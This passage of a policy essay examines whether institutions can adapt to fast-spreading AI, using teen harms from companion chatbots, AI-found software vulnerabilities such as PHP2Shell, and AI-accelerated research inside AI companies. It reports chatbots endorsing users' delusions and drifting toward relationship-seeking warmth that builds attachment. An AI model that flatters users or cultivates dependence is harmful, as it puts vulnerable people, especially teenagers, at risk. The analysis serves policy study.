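| September 2025 | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies to explain how they protect minors; OpenAI introduces parental controls | 36 |
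| October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243, the state's first companion chatbot law | 37 |
| November 2025 | A New York law on AI companions takes effect; Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | 38 |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect | 40 |
| September 2026 | California's governor signs a stricter law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law | 48 |
| October 2026 | New York's governor signs a ban on unsafe chatbot features for minors | 49 |
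| January 2027 | New York's ban takes effect | 52 |
| July 2027 | Most duties under Adam's Law begin | 58 |

The lawsuit came eight months after Setzer's death. The FTC opened its inquiry 11 months later, and California's governor signed SB 243 a month after that. The law took effect three months later, 23 months after the death. These steps overlapped, and California's legislators were working on SB 243 before the FTC acted.

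Companies responded at different speeds. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued. Character.AI announced smaller safety measures when Setzer's mother sued, but took 13 months to end open-ended chats for minors. Italy made the quickest official response, using an existing privacy law. It fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026).

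SB 243 requires fairly little. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and have a protocol for responding to suicide and self-harm risks. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. The law also lets people sue without waiting for a regulator to act.

Adam's Law goes much further. Operators must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, Eichen and Leong explain. Operators that admit children must assess risks before releasing a new chatbot, submit to independent audits, and turn off push notifications and memory of past conversations by default. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York's ban covers 12 categories of features, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm.

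### Evidence of harm

The best controlled evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that differed in warmth. The researchers varied the warmth by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with seeking a relationship. The warmest version joked, claimed experiences of its own and expressed interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

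The warmer versions produced more attachment. Sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than with the colder versions, and the wish for future AI companionship was about 6 points higher. Yet people enjoyed the warm versions less as the weeks went by. They first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

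None of this measurably changed their mental health. The difference in emotional health between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% range of −0.05 to 0.05. People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended up slightly worse off than people assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with a group who had talked to the chatbot only once suggests that political conversations helped a little and emotional ones had no effect, though the researchers did not assign people to that group at random.

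*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared daily chatbot use with word games over three weeks and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness in the short term about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. In another study, texting a chatbot every day helped less than texting a randomly chosen fellow student or other peer.

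Given these trials, using a chatbot for a few minutes a day is unlikely to cause adults large harm on average. The trials are much less informative about teenagers who talk to a chatbot for hours each night.

Longer studies give more reason for concern, but weaker evidence about causes. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and continued use was associated with lower well-being. Each additional standard deviation of initial use was associated, through continued use, with well-being only 0.03 standard deviations lower, about the difference between the 50th and 49th percentiles.

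Zhang and colleagues conclude that less time with other people mainly explains the link, but their figures support a weaker claim. For intensity of use, the indirect association through time spent in person is −0.02, while the remaining direct association is −0.06. The direct association is not statistically significant, but it could still be different from zero, and its estimate is the larger of the two. The researchers also measured chatbot use and time with others in the same follow-up survey, so they cannot tell which changed first.

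Loneliness may be both a cause and a result of chatbot use. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults in four countries, found evidence of both when it measured loneliness with a single question. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected.

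In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or by voice and on different kinds of topic. Those who used it longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonelier people may have talked for longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

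The most serious reports concern psychosis and suicide. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* describes a review of 36 cases reported in the media, in which severe outcomes were disproportionately common among adolescents. Such cases can show how a chatbot might make a crisis worse, for instance by endorsing a delusion, but not how often this happens or how many crises chatbots prevent. In one study cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 3% of Replika users credited the app with helping to keep them from suicide.

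Trials will not settle whether companion chatbots raise the risk of suicide among teenagers. Suppose that ten in 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year, and that heavy use of chatbots raised the rate to fifteen. A trial would need about 780,000 teenagers in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. National statistics would not help much either. If 5% of teenagers were heavy users, the national rate would rise by 2.5%, which ordinary yearly variation could easily hide. A serious effect on a small group could therefore go unproven for a long time.

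### Cars, social media and chatbots

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. People can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, and the company's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still dispute the harms of social media. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

After a user's death, the family may find a transcript of everything the user and a companion chatbot wrote to each other, which is better evidence than a history of videos watched. A lawyer can point to a particular reply and ask why the company's safeguards did not prevent it. This makes the severe cases more like those in transport, though a transcript cannot establish what would have happened without the chatbot. The courts have not resolved the question of cause either. Mills reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases,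 but settlements do not decide it.

Loneliness and dependence are closer to the social media end. They build up slowly, have many other causes and give nobody an obvious reason to sue. They are also easy to miss, since McBain and colleagues found that 63% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice told no one about it.

Competition may push chatbots in the same direction as social media feeds. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that their tendency to seek a relationship rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was approaching the moderate level of warmth that produced the most attachment in the experiment. The researchers think developers may be causing this by training models on people's reactions to single conversations, where warmth is most appealing.

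Reputational damage has not protected users' data. Brinsa writes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that Character.AI is in bankruptcy proceedings and that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package including the app and its users' chat histories. It is unclear whether the lawsuits caused the company's financial trouble.

### Surprise and resilience

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the spread of AI companions, and harms such as "AI psychosis", had surprised most observers. They acknowledged in a footnote that people had long expected chatbots to cause problems such as addiction, by analogy with social media, but had not predicted which harms would emerge or how to avoid them. They concluded that policymakers should build resilience and react nimbly, because they cannot predict or prevent every harm. They added that the original essay should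 have made clearer that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as for catastrophes.

The inference is sensible, but it makes the speed of diffusion more important, because people can respond to an unforeseen harm only after someone has been hurt. Resilience depends on noticing trouble early, but the first widely known cases in the United States came to light through lawsuits by grieving parents. McBain and colleagues suggest a less harmful way to get warnings. They want reports on chatbot use to separate crises, requests for clinical help and ordinary emotional conversations, so that outsiders can compare products and track changes.

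### Did institutions respond in time?

On a favourable reading, institutions adapted quickly. California's companion chatbot law took effect 23 months after Setzer's death and 40 months after Character.AI opened. Regulating social media took far longer. About 73% of American teenagers who were online used social networks by 2009, according to figures cited by Common Sense Media, but New York and California did not pass their laws on addictive feeds until 2024. Generative AI reached about 70% of teenagers in 2024, and the first companion chatbot laws took effect within two years.

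Legislators could act this fast partly because they had already regulated social media. Adam's Law uses the age-check standard from California's 2024 social media law when an app cannot supply the user's age, and New York's governor presented the new ban as building on the state's own law about feeds. In September 2026, California enacted restrictions on chatbots and social media together (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Legislators had spent years arguing about children and phones, and they would probably have taken longer to address a harm without such a precedent.

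On the less favourable reading, the rules came after many teenagers had already been exposed to companion chatbots. Nearly three-quarters of American teenagers had tried one before any state had a law in force, and California's strictest requirements are still months from taking effect. A child who was 13 when Character.AI launched will be 17 or 18 by then.

Having tried a chatbot once is a poor measure of exposure. By late 2025, four in five young people had never asked one for mental health advice, and a new group of children reaches its teens every year, so late rules can still protect most future users. The second reading, that institutions acted too late, is right about the deaths and the heaviest early users. It is too soon to say the same about loneliness and dependence, because nobody knows how large the harm is.

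We also do not know whether the rules will work. Adam's Law turns off a chatbot's memory for children by default, but in the British experiment memory made little difference to attachment, while a warm manner made a clear difference. The participants were adults who used the chatbot for a month, so turning off memory may still help children, but legislators had to choose this measure before anyone had tested it on children.

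### Systemic harms under fast diffusion and a capability jump

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that systemic harms deserve serious attention holds even if diffusion is fast. Companion chatbots became a public health concern without superintelligence or even a reorganised workplace. But fast diffusion weakens the premise of institutional adaptation. In the earlier example, adoption takes four years to go from 10% to 90%, and regulators notice the harm at 10%. With the measured delays, a first law would arrive after 23 months, at 48% adoption, and stricter duties after 41 months, at 83%. That is better than the 96% that followed from a five-year delay, but the stricter rules would still come after most people had adopted the product.

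Even 23 months may be close to the fastest institutions can respond, because the victims included children, their families had transcripts, and legislators could copy recent laws. With harms like growing inequality or the decline of the free press, there are no transcripts and no single company to sue. If institutions took fifteen years to respond to such harms, as they did with social media feeds, a technology that spread in four years would have finished spreading long before they acted.

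A capability jump would reach companion users almost immediately. In a factory or a hospital, a better model has little effect until people reorganise their work, but someone who already confides in a chatbot every night needs only an update. The new model might recognise a crisis that the old one missed, and it might also be better at keeping the user talking. Kirk and colleagues found that excessive warmth put people off, which limits how much attachment a developer can produce by simply making a model warmer, but a more capable system could learn how much warmth each user likes. Their experiment used Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, and measuring its effects took a month of conversations. A developer that released a much stronger companion would have millions of users before anyone could complete the same test.

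## AI that finds software vulnerabilities

Attackers benefit from a better AI model the day it becomes available, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about misuse rests on the offence-defence balance and on resilience, not on slow diffusion. Software vulnerabilities, flaws that let outsiders do things a program's makers didn't intend, offer the best test of that conclusion so far, because AI's ability to find them improved greatly within a few months in 2026.

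### The precedent of automated tools

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders have already adapted to tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program vast numbers of unusual inputs and record which ones make it fail. For years these tools have searched on a scale that no unaided person could match, and anyone could download them free. They still came to be used mainly for defence, because cyberdefence organisations paid for most of their development and defenders could use them better, having deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor ask why the step from fuzzers to language models should require extraordinary government intervention when society absorbed the step from unaided experts to fuzzers without it.

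The general reason for optimism in the 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute is that defenders can probe their own systems and fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them. Google, for example, has already built language models into the fuzzing tools it uses on open-source software. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose training models to be useless at finding bugs because determined attackers would build their own tools, leaving only defenders worse off.

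Fuzzing is a weaker precedent than it seems. A fuzzer finds failures, but turning one into a working attack takes a skilled person, and the shortage of such people held attackers back. Recent models can do both. Defenders also lose the advantage of deeper access when the software is open source. And fuzzers are built for one purpose, whereas Thompson, whom Narayanan and Kapoor were answering, worries about dangerous abilities that emerge in general-purpose models without their developers expecting them.

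Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that earlier transitions did not go well. Computer worms, programs that spread by themselves between machines, caused billions of dollars of damage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. For a time, they write, the balance between attackers and defenders was "completely upset", and government help with security might have reduced the harm. The precedent is a reason to expect defenders to recover eventually, but it is little help in predicting how much damage will occur first.

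### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, whose founding members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

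Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the two highest grades, in their software in the first month. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks.

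Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects that much of the internet depends on. Its figures for 22 May show where a backlog formed.

| Stage | Serious vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers (some unchecked) | 530 |
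| Patched | 75 |

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a known patch, partly because many of the reports were recent and maintainers customarily have 90 days before a finder publishes a flaw. Anthropic may also have missed repairs that nobody announced. Another reason is that open-source maintainers are often volunteers. They were already struggling with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

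Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That is probably too low, because 455 of the 530 flaws had no known patch yet, and an average taken so early mostly reflects the quick repairs. Businesses fixing their own code moved much faster. They patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using a less capable model that was already on sale, though Anthropic does not give the severity of those flaws. The slow part was getting a report to a stranger with the time and authority to act on it.

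Glasswing fits the optimistic argument in that defenders had a powerful new tool first and used it on a large scale. But they had it first because Anthropic withheld it from everyone else, which is a restriction on the model, not a downstream defence. Anthropic said it did this because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Narayanan and Kapoor call Glasswing important but insufficient. They grant that restricting access may help in the short run, but point out that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic also expected other companies to have equally capable models soon.

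### PHP2Shell

The programming language PHP runs more than 70% of websites by some estimates. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in.

The first signs of one of these vulnerabilities appeared in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). A developer noticed the problem while fixing something else. Nobody then knew of a practical way to exploit it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this a "structural failure". Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, describes the team as a small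 group of volunteers and contractors with limited time and money.

AI-assisted audits ended the delay. A security firm called Calif began examining PHP on 30 July 2026 under an OpenAI programme, and on 11 August it reported that an attacker could exploit the flaw to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. These independent reports suggest that an attacker with comparable tools could also have found the flaw. The repair then became the Foundation's top priority, and people eventually worked on it around the clock.

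The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, two days before the patch's planned release. That day, according to Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026), their catalogue numbers began circulating online and Calif mistakenly published a video of a successful attack. The next morning Chainguard, a company that had received the patch in advance, published software containing it, which let attackers study the patch while most users were still waiting for it. The PHP developers brought their release forward by a day. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

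Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the patch, and that mass activity began shortly after the patch's release. There were few successful attacks, however. In *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, Greig (2026) reports that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six by 29 October. Another company, Dream, found that one attacker had breached 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. The attacker narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240 targets, then concentrated on two machines that appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream believes the attacker was Chinese and found traces of both American and Chinese AI tools.

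This attacker did not need a committee, a training programme or a reorganisation. The victims were not all poorly funded. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers gained full control of firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks, a founding member of Glasswing, but that no site running WordPress, the popular publishing software, was known to have been compromised by 30 October.

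The early reports should be read with some caution. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks first blamed PHP2Shell for a break-in at a European government agency and then withdrew the claim. The same article describes a campaign, possibly North Korean, that was quietly probing 216 unpatched or partly protected machines at governments, banks, airports and factories. By December, security professionals were debating whether they had overreacted, a question *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) discusses.

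The small number of known breaches supports the view that downstream defences can work, even after a leak. But nobody knows how many attacks the rushed patching and website closures prevented. Dozens of experts said attackers also had to tailor their methods to each kind of target, which took preparation. A more capable model could do much of that tailoring for them.

### Defences have to spread too

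The PHP case allows a direct comparison between the time defenders needed and the time attackers needed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit | −83 |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw | −71 |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack | −4 |
| 20 October | News of the flaws leaks | −1 |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patches | 0 |
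| 23–24 October | Attacker breaches most of the 24 firewalls | 2 to 3 |
| 29 October | Deadline for US federal agencies to install the patches | 8 |

Calif took 12 days to find the flaw, and the PHP developers took 71 days to repair it. The firewall attacker then needed two or three days, while federal agencies had eight. Unlike a school district, those agencies work under orders and to a deadline.

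*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that seven more critical flaws needed patches by 19 November, one of them left by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. Anyone who had updated in October had to update again within a month.

Researchers at Cisco estimated that roughly half of all vulnerable PHP systems might never be patched. One analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, used versions so old that the PHP project no longer fixes them.

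The central difficulty for the misuse conclusion is that downstream defences have to diffuse like any other technology, through the same budgets, approvals and habits. A patch protects nobody until someone installs it. Slow adoption protects a hospital's patients from an untested diagnostic tool, but if the hospital is equally slow to update its servers, the delay helps only attackers.

A simple model shows why faster bug-finding makes this worse even if it helps both sides equally. Suppose attackers find any given flaw at a rate *a* per day and defenders at a rate *d*. The chance that defenders find it first is *d*/(*a* + *d*). They then need *f* days to write and install the patch, and the chance that no attacker finds the flaw in that time is e<sup>−*af*</sup>. Multiplying the two gives the chance that an organisation patches the flaw before any attacker finds it.

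In this example, attackers take 1,000 days on average to find a flaw, and defenders search three times as fast. An AI tool then makes both sides ten times faster. The first factor stays at three-quarters because both sides have sped up equally. The second shrinks because attackers can now find much more during the same delay. In the last column's scenario, only defenders have the tool for the first three months, and attackers find nothing during that time.

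| Days to write and install the patch | Without the tool | Both sides ten times faster | The same, with a three-month head start for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 74% | 65% | 97% |
| 70 | 70% | 37% | 86% |
| 200 | 61% | 10% | 25% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. When flaws were hard to find, an organisation that took 200 days to patch them was almost as safe as one that took two weeks. Once attackers and defenders both search ten times faster, only the slow organisation is at serious risk. A head start for defenders makes the prompt organisation safer than it was before AI, but helps the slow one far less.

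The model overstates the harm from newly found flaws. It counts a flaw as a disaster once an attacker finds it, but the PHP2Shell attackers reached only a tiny fraction of the vulnerable machines. The model also leaves out what attackers learn from the patch itself, so it understates the risk after a fix is released.

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor identify schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as slow organisations that are "under-defended" and at real risk. They want funding for organisations that cannot afford AI-assisted red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also want bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws, to cover more than technology companies' products. They stress that none of this will happen without investment and planning.

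This is the right kind of answer, but red-teaming and bounties mostly uncover more flaws, and Glasswing suggests that flaws are no longer in short supply. People who can repair software and install the repairs are scarce. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation wants the companies that run on PHP to pay for its security work. A school with no security staff probably gains most from help that requires no work from it, such as a supplier that installs updates automatically. Anthropic also recommends basic measures, like requiring a second proof of identity at login, that offer some protection before a patch arrives.

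### A weakness in cryptography

Some flaws have no quick patch. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, the two companies announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

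If two of the most technically capable companies need months to make that switch, a county hospital will need far longer. It has to learn which of its devices use the old methods, wait for suppliers to offer replacements and sometimes buy new equipment. This is much more like rewiring a factory than installing an update. If the weaknesses affect encryption as well as the digital signatures that prove who sent a message, even a quick switch may not be enough, because an eavesdropper who has stored old messages could still read them later.

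The disclosure also bears on the claim that harm arises at deployment, because the dangerous knowledge existed before either company had released the model that produced it. Defenders got a warning only because the companies chose to give one. As with PHP2Shell, separate teams made similar discoveries at about the same time, so defenders may not have long before attackers do the same.

### Biological misuse

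A biological attack still requires physical steps that a computer attack does not. Narayanan and Kapoor list obtaining materials, gaining access to specialised equipment and having the tacit know-how to use it. AI may make information easier to find, but a society can put obstacles at each of these later steps. It can require companies that make DNA to order to screen requests for dangerous sequences, track access to hazardous materials, and pay trusted experts to look for gaps. These defences also have to reach far fewer parties than a software patch does, because there are few suppliers of made-to-order DNA compared with the millions of people who run a server. However, one careless supplier can defeat the precautions taken by the others.

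*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. The trial used models available in the summer of 2025, and a stronger model could supply more of the know-how that novices lack, though not the materials.

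### Misuse if AI spreads fast or improves suddenly

Fast diffusion could make society safer from this kind of misuse, though not from most of the harms in the earlier cases. If hospitals and schools adopted AI that repaired their software within days, they would move from the bottom row of the table towards the top. The gain depends on which uses spread first. A school that adopts AI agents with access to its accounts without repairing its servers gives attackers more targets. The conclusion about misuse therefore still holds under fast diffusion if defences spread along with other uses of AI, which at present happens mainly in large companies.

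A sudden jump in AI capability would make it much harder for organisations to patch in time. If a new model made attackers and defenders another ten times faster, an organisation that needs two weeks to patch would have an 18% chance of closing a hole in time, down from 65%. To get back to 65%, it would have to write and install patches in about a day and a half. AI can speed up writing patches, but the PHP developers lost most of two years to disagreement over which repair to choose. Each choice would break someone's software, and a better model would not by itself resolve that disagreement.

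Narayanan and Kapoor would still be right that the lasting defences lie outside the model. Restrictions leak, rival developers catch up within months, and they warn in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a society relying on restriction alone will suffer more when it fails. But after a jump in capability, downstream defences would work only if defenders had time to put them in place, and the main way to get that time is for a company to hold the model back, by choice or by government order. Glasswing gave some defenders a few months. If Anthropic had published the model for anyone to download on the first day, attackers would have been running the same search while the PHP developers were choosing between repairs.

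## AI research inside the AI companies

An AI company can use a model that it hasn't released to the public. Anthropic's researchers were working with Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, and the company announced the model the following month, offering it only to selected organisations. AI companies also face few of the limits that slow adoption in hospitals and carmakers. Their staff know AI better than any other workforce, work on computers, and need no permit to try a new model in their work. These companies are therefore the hardest test of Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, which relies partly on organisations being slow to trust AI.

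### The adopters that matter most

In *AI 2027*, the adopters that matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military. The AI Futures Project gives the companies the central role because AI that speeds up AI research produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. It concedes that factories face more obstacles than laboratories, but it expects a company that already has superintelligent AI to use it against those obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. If so, even a twenty-year delay in hospitals adopting today's models would matter little.

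In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that AI development already relied heavily on AI. They thought a gradual increase in automation was more likely than a single moment when a company achieves recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project agrees there will be no such moment. Its forecasts use smooth curves that become very steep, which it compares to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than its neighbour.

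Calling AI progress "gradual" leaves open whether it speeds up or slows down. Suppose AI becomes twice as capable, by some measure, in the first year. Better AI then speeds up research, while the remaining improvements become harder to find. Each doubling might take 80% as long as the one before if the speed-up is the stronger effect, or 120% as long if the growing difficulty is.

| Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Doublings completed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
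|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 120% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

After four years, AI is 128 times as capable in the top row and 8 times as capable in the bottom row. The top row would reach infinity after five years, so something must stop that growth before then. Capability grows without jumps in every row, and the rows are hard to tell apart for the first two years.

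### What AI does in AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the company's research institute, reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and doesn't measure their quality.

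Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, has examined what the eightfold figure implies if work other than coding is the bottleneck. If engineers used to spend a share *c* of their time coding, and each useful line still requires as much planning and checking as before, even instant coding could multiply output by at most 1/(1 − *c*). An eightfold rise is then possible only if coding used to take at least seven-eighths of their time, and few engineers spend that much time on it. So either AI speeds up the other work too, or much of the new code is worth less than the old. Anthropic's staff do use Claude for jobs they would otherwise have left undone, such as long-deferred cleanup.

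Estimates of the overall gain vary. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey, criticising its small sample and the framing of its questions. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimates that AI speeds up research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI by about 1.6 times.

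The length of the tasks that AI can complete is also growing. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take twelve hours. Anthropic says this length now doubles roughly every four months, instead of every seven as before. At that pace, it would reach 96 hours, or about twelve working days, within a year. The measure only requires a model to succeed half the time, so a model that can do long tasks may still have the unreliability that Narayanan complains of.

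Two of Anthropic's tests show where AI is strong and where it isn't. In one, Claude has to make a small training program run as fast as possible without breaking it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude's average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026.

The other test concerns judgement. The researchers took 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models, including Mythos Preview, what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. But in a separate set of 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

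OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Coding agents have spread far more slowly through ordinary firms. Even at OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

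### Do the gains compound?

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen people. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

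METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the test scores. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that this may be because the figures understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because its recent models are less tuned to the tests than their rivals. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

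OpenAI has published similar evidence, a measure of how badly its models predict unseen text before the later stages of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this error fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Overall progress has not necessarily sped up by the same factor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI had greatly improved its models in between through later training. He also reports a suspicion that the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement.

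Whether AI can keep speeding up its own development depends partly on what drives progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that recent gains have come more from better algorithms than from bigger computers. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. A new data centre takes years to build, but a researcher can find a better algorithm at any time, and so could an AI. Progress through algorithms therefore weakens one of the few limits that Narayanan and Kapoor placed on the speed of invention, the cost of hardware. The limit remains because researchers need computers to test their ideas, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

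The effects of better algorithms and more hardware are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some algorithms help only in large training runs. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Some of the progress credited to better algorithms therefore also required more hardware, and AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could not repeat it. Davidson guesses that the effect is small and wants companies to publish the data needed to check.

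In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models now help to improve themselves. But he argues that an intelligence explosion would also require this loop to run without people, produce a bigger improvement each time, and lose no efficiency as it goes. He expects friction to prevent such an explosion, and progress to look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve in hindsight.

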